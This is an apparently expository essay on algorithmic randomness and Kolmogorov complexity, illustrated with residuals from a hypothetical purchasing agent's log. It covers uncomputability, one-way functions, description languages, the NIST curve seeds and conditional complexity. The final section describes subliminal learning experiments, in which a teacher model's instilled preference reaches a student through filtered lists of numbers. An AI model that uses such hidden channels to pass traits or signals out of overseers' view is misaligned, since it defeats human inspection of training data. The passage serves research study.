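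To certify that a residual's deficiency is below 20 bits, an analyst must prove that K exceeds the benchmark minus 20 bits. With a 10% miss rate, the benchmark grows by 0.469 bits per choice, so it passes 100,000 bits after about 213,000 choices. For logs much longer than that, no such proof exists in set theory, even if every miss came from radioactive decay.

Evidence for a pattern is much easier to share than evidence that there is none, which can only be a list of failed attempts to find one. Someone who finds a pattern in the misses can hand over a program, and anyone can run it and compare the output with the log. For Residual B, in which every tenth choice is a miss, this takes a fraction of a second. The check is the same whether the program was found by luck or after years of work.

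### What the theorems leave open

These theorems are easy to overstate. Uncomputability means that no single program gives the right answer for every string, although some program does for any one string. If the complexity of the agent's residual is 463 bits, then the program "print 463" is correct, but it is hard to know that 463 is the right number.

Chaitin's theorem also doesn't rule out certificates for short logs. For a log of 1,000 choices, a certificate would have to prove that K is above 449, which is far below the limit of 100,000. But the obvious way to find such a proof would be to show, for each of up to 2⁴⁵⁰ programs, that it never prints the residual, and that is too many programs for anyone to check.

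The limit also depends on the axioms. A mathematician could toss a coin a million times and add the axiom that the resulting string has a complexity above 900,000 bits. The axiom is almost certainly true, and the enlarged system proves it trivially. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a program that lists the enlarged system's proofs has to contain the million digits, which raises the system's limit by about a million bits. But the mathematician's only reason to believe the axiom is that the digits came from a coin.

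Reasoning from the source of the digits is legitimate. Suppose an engineer inspects the purchasing agent and finds that a counter of radioactive decays triggers the misses, as in Residual A. The engineer can then infer that the residual very probably has no program of 449 bits or fewer, because the chance of a deficiency of 20 bits or more was below one in a million. Chaitin's theorem allows this inference because it limits only what can be deduced from axioms, and the engineer relies on a physical fact and accepts a small probability of error. An analyst who has only the log lacks that fact.

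### Barrett and Huttegger on quantum coin tosses

The engineer assumes that radioactive decay is random. Barrett and Huttegger (2019), in *Quantum Randomness and Underdetermination*, ask what evidence anyone could have for such a belief. Their example is an endless series of quantum measurements, each of which, according to standard theory, is equally likely to give 0 or 1. They argue that even if the data are statistically uniform, so that past frequencies are a good guide to future ones, the results may provide no evidence that a random process produced them.

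No program can read the digits of an infinite sequence and output "yes" exactly when the sequence is Martin-Löf random. Such a program would have to output "yes" after reading finitely many digits, so it would give the same answer if all the later digits were zeros, even though that sequence is not random. The same argument shows that no program can separate Martin-Löf random sequences from those that are merely Schnorr random, a looser standard that rules out only bets with a guaranteed rate of winning.

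Barrett and Huttegger imagine a "nonstandard" law of nature that produces only sequences that are Schnorr random but not Martin-Löf random. A fair coin has probability zero of producing such a sequence, so results under this law would be neither random nor independent. Yet every finite stretch of them would look patternless. They argue that someone who gives the nonstandard law even a tiny probability could never find data that favour the standard law over it. They accept that data can correct a wrong frequency or reveal a simple pattern like 010101. They also accept that there would be plenty of evidence of randomness if it meant only unpredictability for a particular predictor, as Eagle proposes. But they object that this would make quantum randomness a fact about physicists, when the theory is supposed to describe the world.

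The pseudorandom Residual C can still be detected despite their argument, since it would fail even Schnorr's standard if it continued forever. An analyst who suspects its generator can try all 4.3 billion seeds, which takes about twelve hours at 100,000 seeds per second. If one reproduces the log, chance is no longer a credible explanation. If none does, as will almost certainly happen with Residual A, the analyst can rule out this generator. So the log in A is evidence for chance over some rivals, including this generator and the rule behind B.

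It is less clear how much the nonstandard law should worry the analyst. The probabilities of all finite strings determine a probability distribution completely. If the nonstandard law gave every finite string the same probability as a fair coin does, it would be the law of a fair coin, and would produce Martin-Löf random sequences with probability 1. So it must give some finite strings different probabilities. Someone who knew its probabilities could use them to bet against the fair coin, and if the data were random, the bettor's capital would almost certainly shrink towards zero. That would be evidence against the nonstandard law.

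Barrett and Huttegger avoid this objection by considering only inquirers who can calculate no more than a program can. No program can calculate the nonstandard law's probabilities. If one could, a bettor using them would win at a guaranteed rate on almost all the sequences the law produces, and those sequences would not be Schnorr random. The conclusion therefore holds for such inquirers, but only against a rival that gives them no usable probabilities for any log. The log can still provide ordinary evidence about whether the agent's misses come from a decay counter, a known generator or a bug.

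### Programs with a time limit

The trouble comes from programs that might run forever, so one remedy is to set a time limit. Let Kᵗ(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps, where t is a function of the length of x, such as its square. Kᵗ is computable because we can run every candidate program up to the limit and discard any that haven't finished.

For the agent's log, however, confirming that no program of 449 bits or fewer prints the residual could mean running about 3 × 10¹³⁵ programs. A computer that tested a billion billion programs per second would need about 3 × 10¹¹⁷ seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

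*On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) showed that whether there is a shortcut depends on whether one-way functions exist, which is the central open question of cryptography. A one-way function is easy to calculate, but no efficient program can reverse it with more than a negligible chance of success. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a candidate, because recovering the primes from the product seems to be hard for ordinary computers. Private-key encryption, digital signatures and secure pseudorandom generators are possible only if one-way functions exist.

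Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist if and only if Kᵗ is "mildly hard on average". Mildly hard on average means that there is a fixed polynomial p such that, for all large enough n, every efficient program gets Kᵗ wrong for at least a fraction 1/p(n) of strings of length n. The result holds for any polynomial time limit of at least (1 + ε)n steps, where ε is a positive constant.

Suppose first that Kᵗ is hard in this sense. Consider a function that takes a number ℓ and a program of ℓ bits, runs the program for t steps, and returns ℓ and whatever the program printed. Reversing this function means finding a program of a given length that prints a given string. Anyone who could do this reliably could find Kᵗ for most strings by trying ℓ = 1, 2, 3, ... until a reversal succeeded. So the function must be at least somewhat hard to reverse, and a standard technique turns any such function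 into a full one-way function.

Now suppose that one-way functions exist. Cryptographers can use them to build a pseudorandom generator, whose output no efficient program can tell apart from coin tosses. The output has a low Kᵗ, because the generator's code and seed reproduce it quickly, whereas almost all strings of coin tosses have a high Kᵗ. An efficient program that always calculated Kᵗ correctly could therefore tell the two apart, which is impossible. But a program that is usually correct might still be wrong on all the pseudorandom strings, since these are rare. Liu and Pass solved this with a generator whose output is only slightly longer than its seed and preserves nearly all of the seed's randomness. Its outputs are common enough that a program with a low error rate can't get them all wrong.

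The theorem is limited to "mild" hardness because guessing the length of a string is a trivial way to estimate its Kᵗ. For strings of 1,000 coin tosses, this guess is within about 10 bits of the true value roughly 99.9% of the time. Liu and Pass point out that any efficient program that did even slightly better could break one-way functions. An analyst who calls every residual noise is similarly right about nearly all logs that chance produces, but wrong about every log like C.

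If one-way functions exist, a better generator could also protect C from the twelve-hour search. With a secure generator and a 256-bit seed, there would be too many seeds to try. A long log would still have a very short description, but no efficient test could be expected to detect that.

Liu and Pass considered strings in which 0 and 1 are equally likely, unlike the agent's hits and misses. *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression* (2024) extends the connection to other distributions. It shows that one-way functions exist if and only if compressing strings almost down to K, the complexity without a time limit, is hard on average for some distribution that a program can sample efficiently. That distribution need not be the agent's noise model.

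Without a time limit, the compression and betting definitions of randomness classify the same infinite sequences as random. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) proves that if one-way functions exist, a related agreement fails when programs and gamblers are limited to polynomial time. This can happen because a pseudorandom sequence can have short descriptions that are quick to decode but that no fast gambler can find.

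None of this strengthens Chaitin's theorem. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) stresses that Liu and Pass's result is about descriptions with a time limit, whereas certifying randomness involves no such limit. No known theorem connects the two quantitatively.

### One-way functions after October 2026

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. According to Quanta Magazine (2024), complexity theorists have struggled for 50 years to show that seemingly hard problems really are hard. A proof that one-way functions exist would settle the P versus NP problem, still open in December 2026, which is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Finding a short program for a residual within a polynomial time limit is a problem whose solutions are easy to check, since anyone can run a proposed program. If P equals NP, there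 is an efficient way to compute Kᵗ, and one-way functions do not exist.

A related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, turned out to be false in October 2026. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that involve three variables each. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, describes an algorithm from OpenAI that beats this bound. Apart from a polynomial factor, its running time is

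2^O(n log log n / √(log n)),

which falls below 2ᶜⁿ for every positive c once n is large enough. Anthropic published its own refutation, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports that a simpler one followed a month later.

Some arguments for one-way functions have therefore lost their premise. For example, *Cryptography from Lossy Reductions* gave conditions under which one-way functions would exist if the hypothesis were true. One-way functions may still exist, because they only have to resist algorithms that run in polynomial time, and the new algorithm is far slower than that. Fortnow adds that the algorithm gives nothing new for some other famous hard problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

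The refutation does slightly change what is known about searching for short programs. Fortnow's post includes a result, first noticed by Bernardo Subercaseaux, that if a multitape Turing machine (a standard theoretical computer) can check solutions to a problem in T steps, then a computer can solve the problem in 2^O(T (log log T)³ / √(log T)) steps. If the time limit for Kᵗ is proportional to the length n of the string, then T is too, and for very long strings this is faster than trying all of the roughly 2ⁿ programs. If the limit is n², the formula gives more than 2ⁿ steps, so the result doesn't help.

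In practice, nothing changes for the purchasing agent. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer's memory. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will beat the method that practical 3-SAT programs already use.

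### How well AI models find short programs

An analyst who can't prove that a residual has no pattern can still look for one, and AI models that write code are an obvious tool for the search. *The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) measured how well such models do this by giving each one a sequence of bytes and asking for the shortest Python program that prints it. Some sequences were 128-byte samples of recorded speech, Wikipedia text and human DNA, each about as much data as the agent's 1,000 hits and misses. Others came from random programs in a small language that builds sequences by simple steps, such as counting up, repeating, reversing and interleaving.

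Because the researchers ran every program and compared its output with the original, a model couldn't get credit for a pattern that wasn't there. They stopped each program after five seconds, so the test measured time-limited complexity.

The models did poorly. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a correct program for 54% of the text sequences, 50% of the DNA sequences and 45% of the synthetic ones. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B did so for 7%, 25% and 33%. Even the correct programs were usually too long. On the synthetic data, GPT-4o's correct programs were on average 1.65 times as long as the same sequences compressed with gzip, an ordinary compression tool, even though the programs had been compressed with gzip too. Yoran and colleagues examined samples of correct programs and found that more than 95% of those for natural data simply repeated the input, compared with 20% of those for synthetic data.

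They also trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a million pairs of synthetic sequences and the programs that produced them. It solved 92.5% of new synthetic sequences, which had the kinds of pattern it had trained on, with programs 0.56 times as long as gzip's output. But it almost never produced a correct program for the natural data.

The synthetic results are the most useful for judging a failed search, because those sequences had simple rules behind them and GPT-4o still failed to write a correct program for 55% of them. If it failed to find a program for the agent's residual, that would be weak evidence that no short program exists. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models are much stronger. In his November 2026 post, Fortnow writes that he did not foresee AI models finding mathematical proofs themselves within five years. To measure how much a newer model's failure means, the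 analyst could hide known patterns in artificial logs with the same miss rate and count how many the model misses.

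## How the choice of description language changes the verdict

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Python can repeat a string with an asterisk, so the program for Residual B, which has a miss on every tenth choice, took only 192 bits. A language without that operator would need a loop. A theorem limits how much the choice of language can change the length of the shortest program, but the limit is often too loose to help with a log of 1,000 choices.

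### The invariance theorem

Let U and V be two universal languages, and let K_U(x) and K_V(x) be the lengths of the shortest programs that print x in each. The invariance theorem says that there is a constant c, the same for every string x, such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

The proof uses the fact that a universal language can imitate any other. U therefore has a translator for V, which is a string t that makes U treat whatever follows it as a program in V. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, proves the theorem in this form:

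1. Let p be the shortest program in V that prints x.
2. Then t followed by p is a program in U that prints x, so K_U(x) ≤ (length of t) + K_V(x).
3. V also has a translator for U, say t′, so K_V(x) ≤ (length of t′) + K_U(x).

The constant c is the length of the longer translator. It doesn't depend on x, because the same translator works for every program.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that c is small. Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, point out that the constants for programming languages vary so widely that they matter a great deal in practice. If the translator between two languages takes 100,000 bits, the theorem doesn't help us judge a residual whose benchmark is 469 bits.

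The verdict on residual C, whose misses come from a pseudorandom generator, can depend on the description language. The 900-bit Python program for C uses Python's built-in generator. Suppose that a language without that generator needs another 800 characters, or 6,400 bits, to define it. The benchmark grows by 0.469 bits per choice, so the Python program becomes shorter than the benchmark after about 1,900 choices, and the program in the other language only after about 15,600. An analyst with a log of 10,000 choices would therefore find a clear pattern using Python but none using the other language.

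### Languages built to order

The disagreement can be much worse if someone designs the language to fit the data. Müller takes a string of a million coin tosses, which almost certainly has no short program in any ordinary language, and defines a new language. In it, the program "0" prints that string, and any program that starts with "1" runs the rest of its digits as a program in a chosen ordinary language. The new language is universal because it can run every program from the ordinary one with one extra bit, yet its shortest program for the million digits is one bit long.

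The same trick works for Residual A, whose misses come from radioactive decay. In a language with a special command for printing A, its complexity is one bit and its randomness deficiency is 468 bits.

Dennett considers a similar trick in a footnote to his discussion of printed frames of 900 dots. Someone could name the frames A, B, C and so on, and transmit a whole frame by sending one letter. Dennett replies that the naming system has to be general. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames, so if every frame has a name, the longest name takes 900 bits, as many as listing the dots.

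This is a good answer to someone who wants to name every frame, but Müller's language names only one string and describes all others in the usual way, with one extra bit each. A stronger reply is to count the definition of the language as part of the description. If the analyst has to define the special command in Python before using it, the definition must contain Residual A itself, which takes about 464 bits, and the saving disappears.

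### Infinite sequences

The choice of language doesn't affect which infinite sequences are Martin-Löf random. By the Levin–Schnorr theorem, a sequence is random exactly when the deficiencies of its beginnings stay bounded, and changing the language changes each deficiency by at most a constant c bits. If the deficiencies stayed below 50 in the old language, they stay below 50 + c in the new one, and unbounded deficiencies remain unbounded.

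The definition by tests leads to the same conclusion without counting any bits, because every universal language can express the same tests.

A language built to give a random sequence a short description can do so for only a finite part of it. Shalizi describes a language in which the program "!" prints a favourite sequence, and remarks that the trick doesn't keep working. A command can contain the first 1,000 digits of an endless residual, or the first billion, but the program still has to supply the later digits. A language with a short command for every beginning of a random sequence would have to contain infinitely many digits, and no machine could run it.

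The choice of language is therefore a problem only for finite residuals, such as the agent's.

### The seeds of the NIST elliptic curves

A set of numbers in cryptography looked patternless for 26 years and then turned out to have short descriptions. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published several elliptic curves, which are equations that computers use to create and check digital signatures. Each curve came with a 160-bit number called a seed, and a scrambling function called SHA-1 turned this seed into part of the equation. The seed for the most popular curve, P-256, was

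C49D3608 86E70493 6A6678E1 139D26B7 819F7E90

in hexadecimal notation, where each character stands for four bits. As Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts, the seeds came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking agency, which gave no explanation. Some people suspected that the agency had chosen them to produce curves it could break.

According to rumour, an NSA employee called Jerry Solinas made the seeds by scrambling English sentences that he later forgot. In 2023, Valsorda offered $12,288 to anyone who could recover the sentences (*Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*). One person recalled a sentence like "Jerry deserves a raise." Even if that had been right, it would have counted as a short description only in some languages. At 8 bits per character, the sentence takes 184 bits, which is more than the seed. In a language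 with a numbered list of 4,096 common words and names, its four words take 48 bits.

The true explanation came in October 2026, when a team at Anthropic claimed the bounty. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, checked the explanation by writing a separate program. Someone had fed the time on a computer's clock into drand48, a standard generator in the C library. The generator produced one byte after another, and each run of 20 bytes was a candidate seed. The software skipped candidates that didn't give a valid curve. The P-256 seed is candidate number 1,842 from the clock value 871696354, or 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

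The clock value takes 30 bits and the candidate number 11, so 41 bits identify the seed for anyone who has the program. The length of the program depends on the language. In a compact language with 8-bit commands and drand48 built in, we can allow ten commands, or 80 bits, for starting the generator, skipping to the right candidate and printing it. The full description then takes 41 + 80 = 121 bits, which is 39 bits shorter than the seed. If the seed came from coin tosses, a saving this large would have a probability of less than one in 500 billion.

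In a language without drand48, the description must include the generator's algorithm. The generator stores a 48-bit number and at each step multiplies it by 25,214,903,917, adds 11 and keeps the last 48 bits. The constants take about 60 bits, and ten more commands for the arithmetic bring the added length to about 140 bits. The description now takes 261 bits, which is longer than the seed, so by this measure the same seed has no pattern.

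The extra description length matters less when one program produces several seeds. Valsorda lists ten published seeds that come from only six clock values. Describing all ten takes 180 bits for the clock values plus 16 bits per seed, 13 for the candidate number and 3 to select the clock value. The table leaves out a few bits of bookkeeping.

| | P-256 seed alone | Five NIST seeds | Ten published seeds |
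|---|---|---|---|
| Quoting the seeds | 160 bits | 800 bits | 1,600 bits |
| Language with drand48 | 121 bits | 295 bits | 420 bits |
| Language without drand48 | 261 bits | 435 bits | 560 bits |
| Extra cost per seed | 140 bits | 28 bits | 14 bits |

With ten seeds, the descriptions in both languages are more than 1,000 bits shorter than the seeds. But the explanation would have been convincing even for the P-256 seed alone. The generator was already part of standard Unix software in 1997, so nobody could have designed it to print that seed, and a language that includes it is a fair choice.

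The discovery also limits what the NSA could have hidden in the seeds. Valsorda reports that the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to steer the choice towards a hypothetical class of weak curves, and that this method would have needed about 70 bits of freedom. Someone who could pick any second in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, would have had barely 30 bits.

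Up to the last published seed from each clock value, the generator produced 21 candidates that passed every known check, but only ten of them appeared in the standards. The absence of the other eleven is still unexplained. Valsorda considered whether the checking software drew numbers from the same generator and so used up some candidates, but the irregular gaps between the published seeds count against this. Another possibility is a bug that gave the wrong answer half the time.

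These skips form their own 21-digit residual. Even a perfect explanation could save at most 21 bits, less than three characters of Python. No program in an ordinary language could be short enough to show a pattern in them, so an explanation would need other evidence, such as the original software.

### Grue

Counting the length of the language's definition works against a special command for Residual A, because the command takes a long definition in Python. But sometimes two languages take equally long to define in terms of each other. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this problem in the 1950s with an invented colour word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, but the two words lead to conflicting predictions about emeralds first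 examined after that date.

Goodman answered the objection that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions a date. He argued that which definitions mention a date depends on which words we start with. Suppose "bleen" describes things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise.

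The same thing can happen with the purchasing agent. Imagine a variant of Python that swaps 0s and 1s in its output from the 1,001st digit onwards. In both languages, the program print('0000000001'*100) prints Residual B. Suppose two analysts, one using Python and the other using the variant, change 100 to 200 to forecast the next thousand choices. The Python user predicts a miss on every tenth choice and hits on the rest, and the other analyst predicts the reverse. They have the same data and program, and each thinks the other has added an arbitrary change after choice 1,000.

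The shortest translators in the two directions have exactly the same length, so comparing them can't settle the argument. To imitate the variant, Python needs an instruction to swap hits and misses after the thousandth digit. The variant needs the same instruction to imitate Python, because swapping twice restores the original.

Goodman's own solution was to prefer what he called entrenched words, which people have already used successfully for many predictions. This favours "green" over "grue" and Python over the variant. It also favours a language with drand48, which programmers had used for years, over one with a command for the P-256 seed. But the choice of language then depends on human history, so mathematics alone does not separate pattern from noise.

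### The search for a natural language

Several people have looked for a language that deserves priority regardless of its history. The computer scientist John Tromp proposed measuring complexity with very small universal machines. His binary lambda calculus, a minimal language built from functions, can express an interpreter for itself in a little over 200 bits. Using such a language helps by making the constants concrete, since anyone can write a program in it and count the bits.

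But a small interpreter doesn't prove that a language is natural. One of Müller's proofs uses a language that ignores a leading 0 and runs the remaining digits as a program in the same language. The single bit "0" is therefore the language's interpreter for itself, and a designer can add this feature to almost any language. Anyone defending Tromp's machine as natural has to argue that its definition is simple, but judging that requires another language in which to write the definition.

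Müller tried to rank the languages by how hard each is to imitate in the others, because unnatural languages seem hard to imitate. The language with a special command for a million coin tosses can imitate an ordinary one with a single extra bit, but the ordinary language needs all million digits to imitate it.

To turn this into a measure, Müller imagined feeding random bits to a universal language. After each bit, the language either behaves like a different language or stays the same. If this random walk spent a stable share of its time at each universal language, that share could measure how natural the language is.

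Müller then proved that no such shares exist. The proof constructs an endless chain of universal languages M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. Language Mᵢ reads i bits, turns into an ordinary language if all of them are zeros, and otherwise turns into the next language in the chain. The probability of never leaving the chain is

(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/8) × … ≈ 0.289.

A walk that enters the chain can therefore wander off for good, and this prevents the shares from settling down.

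Some restricted sets of languages do have stable shares. In one example, every language in the set switches to a particular standard language whenever a certain word appears in its input. But someone has to choose the word and the standard language. Müller also proved that if a set has stable shares, it still has them after the outputs of all its languages are renamed in the same way. For instance, if every language swaps Residual A and Residual B in its outputs, then within the renamed set A has the short program and B looks like noise.

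Müller thinks this ambiguity makes it impossible to remove the constants, because there are always several ways to encode a physical situation as a string. For a box of gas, for example, a physicist could list the particles' positions before or after their velocities. His argument is sound if the aim is to remove the constants completely. But the most ordinary changes of encoding need only a short program. Dennett notes that a printed frame of black bars no longer looks regular if we write the same dots as hexadecimal digits, yet a few lines of code convert one into the other, so its complexity barely changes. An encoding that exchanges A and B, however, has to contain all the irregular digits of A.

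Delahaye and Zenil instead looked for agreement among several models of computation by comparing how often each one produces each string. If the frequencies are similar across models, this suggests that they are natural and could support a stable definition of K. Such agreement would be reassuring in practice because it would show that the result doesn't depend on one odd machine. But it can't answer Müller's argument, since the same models with renamed outputs would agree with each other equally well.

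### Choosing the language before the data

The compression test's limit on false alarms holds in any language the analyst chose before seeing the log, so the analyst doesn't need a privileged language to show that a residual has a pattern. A language that exchanges A and B meets this condition only if its designer guessed A in advance, which has a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁶⁹.

The analyst may even try several languages. If they list 16 beforehand and report the shortest program found in any of them, they should add 4 bits to its length to account fairly for the choice, since specifying one of 16 languages takes 4 bits. If the best program saves 24 bits before this addition, the analyst can claim a saving of 20.

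A poor choice of language doesn't produce more false alarms, but it can make a real pattern look like noise because its description is too long, as happened with the P-256 seed in a language without drand48. An analyst who finds no saving should therefore report only that no short program was found in the languages tried, and name them. The choice of language also affects the length of the rule in a two-part description, so changing the language can change which of two goals ranks higher.

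### Collecting more data

More data can sometimes make up for a poorly chosen description language. The Python variant that swaps hits and misses after choice 1,000 makes a prediction about choice 1,001, which fails if Residual B continues as before. A new variant could move the swap to choice 2,000, but an analyst who must stick to one language can't switch to it.

Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction generalizes the idea. It gives every program whose output begins with the data so far a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the program's length in bits. The forecast for the next digit is a weighted vote of these programs. If the translators between two languages take at most c bits, the weights the two languages give to any string differ by a factor of at most about 2ᶜ. This factor stays fixed as the data accumulate, so forecasts in the two languages eventually converge.

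Some people have seen this theory as a foundation for Occam's razor, the principle that simpler hypotheses deserve preference. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) examines that claim critically and argues that the theory fails two plausible requirements about what a universal predictor should be able to compute. The argument generalises one by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a program can run, it is possible to build an agent that contains a copy of it. Before each choice, the agent runs the copy to see whether it forecasts a hit or a miss, then does the opposite. The predictor is therefore wrong every time, even though the agent follows a fixed program.

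No program can calculate Solomonoff's forecasts exactly, so people have to use approximations. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) argues that this undermines the appeal to more data. Exact forecasts made in different languages converge as data accumulates, but their computable approximations don't always converge. Defenders of the theory therefore can't count on forecasts that are both computable and eventually independent of the language.

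Two analysts using ordinary tools can reach different verdicts on residual C, however long the log gets. Suppose one compresses the log with gzip, and the other has a program that includes C's generator and tries all its seeds. The first analyst's file keeps growing with the log, as it would for true noise, while the second analyst's description hardly grows.

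## How records, background knowledge and computing power change the verdict

Besides a suitable description language, an analyst needs three things to find the pattern in residual C by trying every seed: a log that lists the purchases in the order the agent made them, a correct guess about the generator, and a computer that can test 4.3 billion seeds. If any of the three is missing, C looks like noise however the analyst counts bits.

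### What the log keeps and how it looks

A change of layout can hide a pattern from a reader without removing it from the data. Dennett's printed frame has 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Along each row, ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, so the page shows five black bars. If black is 1 and white is 0, two rows of a perfect frame look like this in hexadecimal notation:

FFC00FFC00FFC00FFC00FFFFF003FF003FF003FF003FF

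The bars are gone, but the repetition is still easy to see. Printing errors make it much harder to see. If one dot in ten flips, about a third of the characters change (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%), and a single flipped dot can turn an F into a 7, B, D or E. On the printed page, the same errors look like specks on a set of bars.

The layout of Residual B matters in the same way. With ten entries to a row, its misses form a solid column down the right-hand edge, but with 64 they form slanting lines that a reader could easily overlook.

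Griffiths and Tenenbaum, in *From Algorithmic to Subjective Randomness* (2003), measured how much presentation affects people's judgments of randomness. They asked 40 students to judge whether sequences of eight heads and tails came from a fair coin or from some other process. Half of the students saw all eight letters at once, and the others saw them one at a time, for 0.3 seconds each. Every student judged 128 sequences, which covers every possible sequence if swapping heads and tails makes no difference.

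Griffiths and Tenenbaum scored the randomness of a sequence by comparing its probability under a fair coin with its probability under a "regular" process. If the regular process gives each string x the probability 2⁻ᴷ⁽ˣ⁾, this score is K(x) minus the length of x, which is the randomness deficiency for a fair coin with its sign reversed. But K takes account of patterns that people don't notice. For example, people are very unlikely to tell the output of a linear congruential generator, such as drand48, from coin tosses. The researchers therefore replaced the universal machine with four simpler ones that differ in how their memory works. All four recognise repeated motifs such as HTHT. Two of them also recognise mirror symmetry, as in THTHHTHT, and two recognise exact duplication, as in HHHTHHHT.

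Symmetry and duplication both helped to explain the judgements of the students who saw whole sequences. The machine that recognised both had a correlation of 0.83 with those judgements, against 0.69 for the machine limited to motifs. For the students who saw one letter at a time, duplication helped to explain the judgements, but symmetry made no statistically significant difference. Griffiths and Tenenbaum conclude that working memory is like a queue, in which the first item to enter is the first to leave. A queue is enough to check whether the second half of a sequence repeats the first, but checking for a mirror image requires going backwards. An analyst who watches purchases scroll past could therefore miss a regularity that would be obvious on a printed page.

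Other changes to a record destroy information. Suppose the company sorts the log of Residual B alphabetically by item and deletes the order numbers. The miss rate is still 10%, but the file no longer shows that the misses fell on every tenth purchase.

Leaving a column out of the log can also make patterned misses look random. Suppose the agent buys from a supplier called Harlow whenever Harlow is one of the two sellers, and otherwise takes the cheaper offer. Harlow is the more expensive seller in 100 choices, scattered haphazardly through the log, and these are the 100 misses. If the log names the suppliers, the rule "Harlow if available, otherwise the cheaper offer" predicts all 1,000 choices. If the log contains only items and prices, the analyst still needs the 464-bit list of misses.

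A weaker preference would also show up in the fuller log. Suppose Harlow is more expensive in 200 choices and the agent picks it in 100 of them, with no further pattern. The list then only needs to identify which 100 of those 200 choices were misses, which takes 196 bits and saves 268.

A faster computer or a different language cannot recover the missing names unless other information in the log identifies them. If all of Harlow's prices end in 99 cents, for example, the price column identifies the supplier almost as well as a name would.

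### Conditional complexity

People looking at the same record can see different patterns in it. Dennett mentions a well-known finding that expert chess players can accurately recall a position from a real game after a brief look, but do much worse when the same pieces are placed at random. Novices find both boards equally hard.

Conditional complexity measures how long a description must be for someone who already knows something. The conditional complexity of x given y is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it receives y as an extra input:

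K(x|y) = min { length of p : U(p, y) = x }.

Let x be the residual for the agent that favours Harlow, and let y be the list of offers. If y includes the suppliers' names, K(x|y) is the length of a one-line rule. Without the names, it is probably close to 464 bits.

Two inequalities limit what background knowledge can do. For some constant c that doesn't depend on x or y,

K(x|y) ≤ K(x) + c and K(x) ≤ K(y) + K(x|y) + c.

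Knowing y can't lengthen the shortest description of x by more than a constant, because a program can ignore y. It can shorten that description by at most about K(y) bits, because a program that isn't given y can first construct it and then use it to print x. A 20-bit hint therefore can't account for hundreds of bits of misses.

The compression test also works with background knowledge y. If the noise model is right, the probability that K(x|y) falls at least k bits below the benchmark is at most 2⁻ᵏ, as long as the misses are independent of y under that model. Suppliers' names meet this condition because they were fixed before the agent chose. Invoice totals violate it because they show which offer the agent accepted, so an analyst who included them in y could "predict" every miss, even if radioactive decay had caused them all.

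### Sampling from a language model

Many AI agents run on language models, whose choices can look random for a reason that conditional complexity makes clear. A language model uses its weights, the numbers set during training, to calculate a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. A sampler then picks one of them with the help of a pseudorandom generator, adds it to the text and repeats the process. As Finzi and colleagues point out, this makes the whole procedure deterministic. Someone who has the weights, the input, the sampler's seed and the exact software can run the model again and reproduce every word. (The software matters because small differences in rounding can change which word the sampler picks.)

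Suppose the purchasing agent is a language model. In 200 choices the two offers are nearly equal, and the model gives each of them a probability of 50%. In the other 800 it almost always takes the cheaper offer. The expected number of misses is 100, and the cost of describing them depends on what the observer has:

| What the observer has | Approximate cost of the misses |
|---|---|
| The log and the 10% miss rate | 469 bits |
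| The weights and inputs as well | 200 bits |
| The weights, inputs and seed | A short instruction to run the model |

The weights show which choices were close, and the seed determines how each one came out, so nothing in the residual is random to an observer who has both.

The unconditional complexity of the log would hardly reflect any of this. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights takes up 128 billion bits. If the description of the residual has to include the weights, it becomes shorter than the benchmark only after about 270 billion choices.

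### Subliminal learning

Experiments on subliminal learning give a striking example of a pattern that one model can pick up and another mostly can't. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and several other groups have since repeated their experiment. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to have some preference, for example with the words "You love owls."
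2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers. Given 192, 437, 362, 144, 711, it might add 654, 823, 571 and so on.
3. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), this filter removed 23–38% of the data in the original experiments.
4. They train another copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never receives the instruction about owls.
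5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

In one of Feng and colleagues' experiments, the teacher loved cats and the student trained on 25,800 lists of numbers. The student then named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time.

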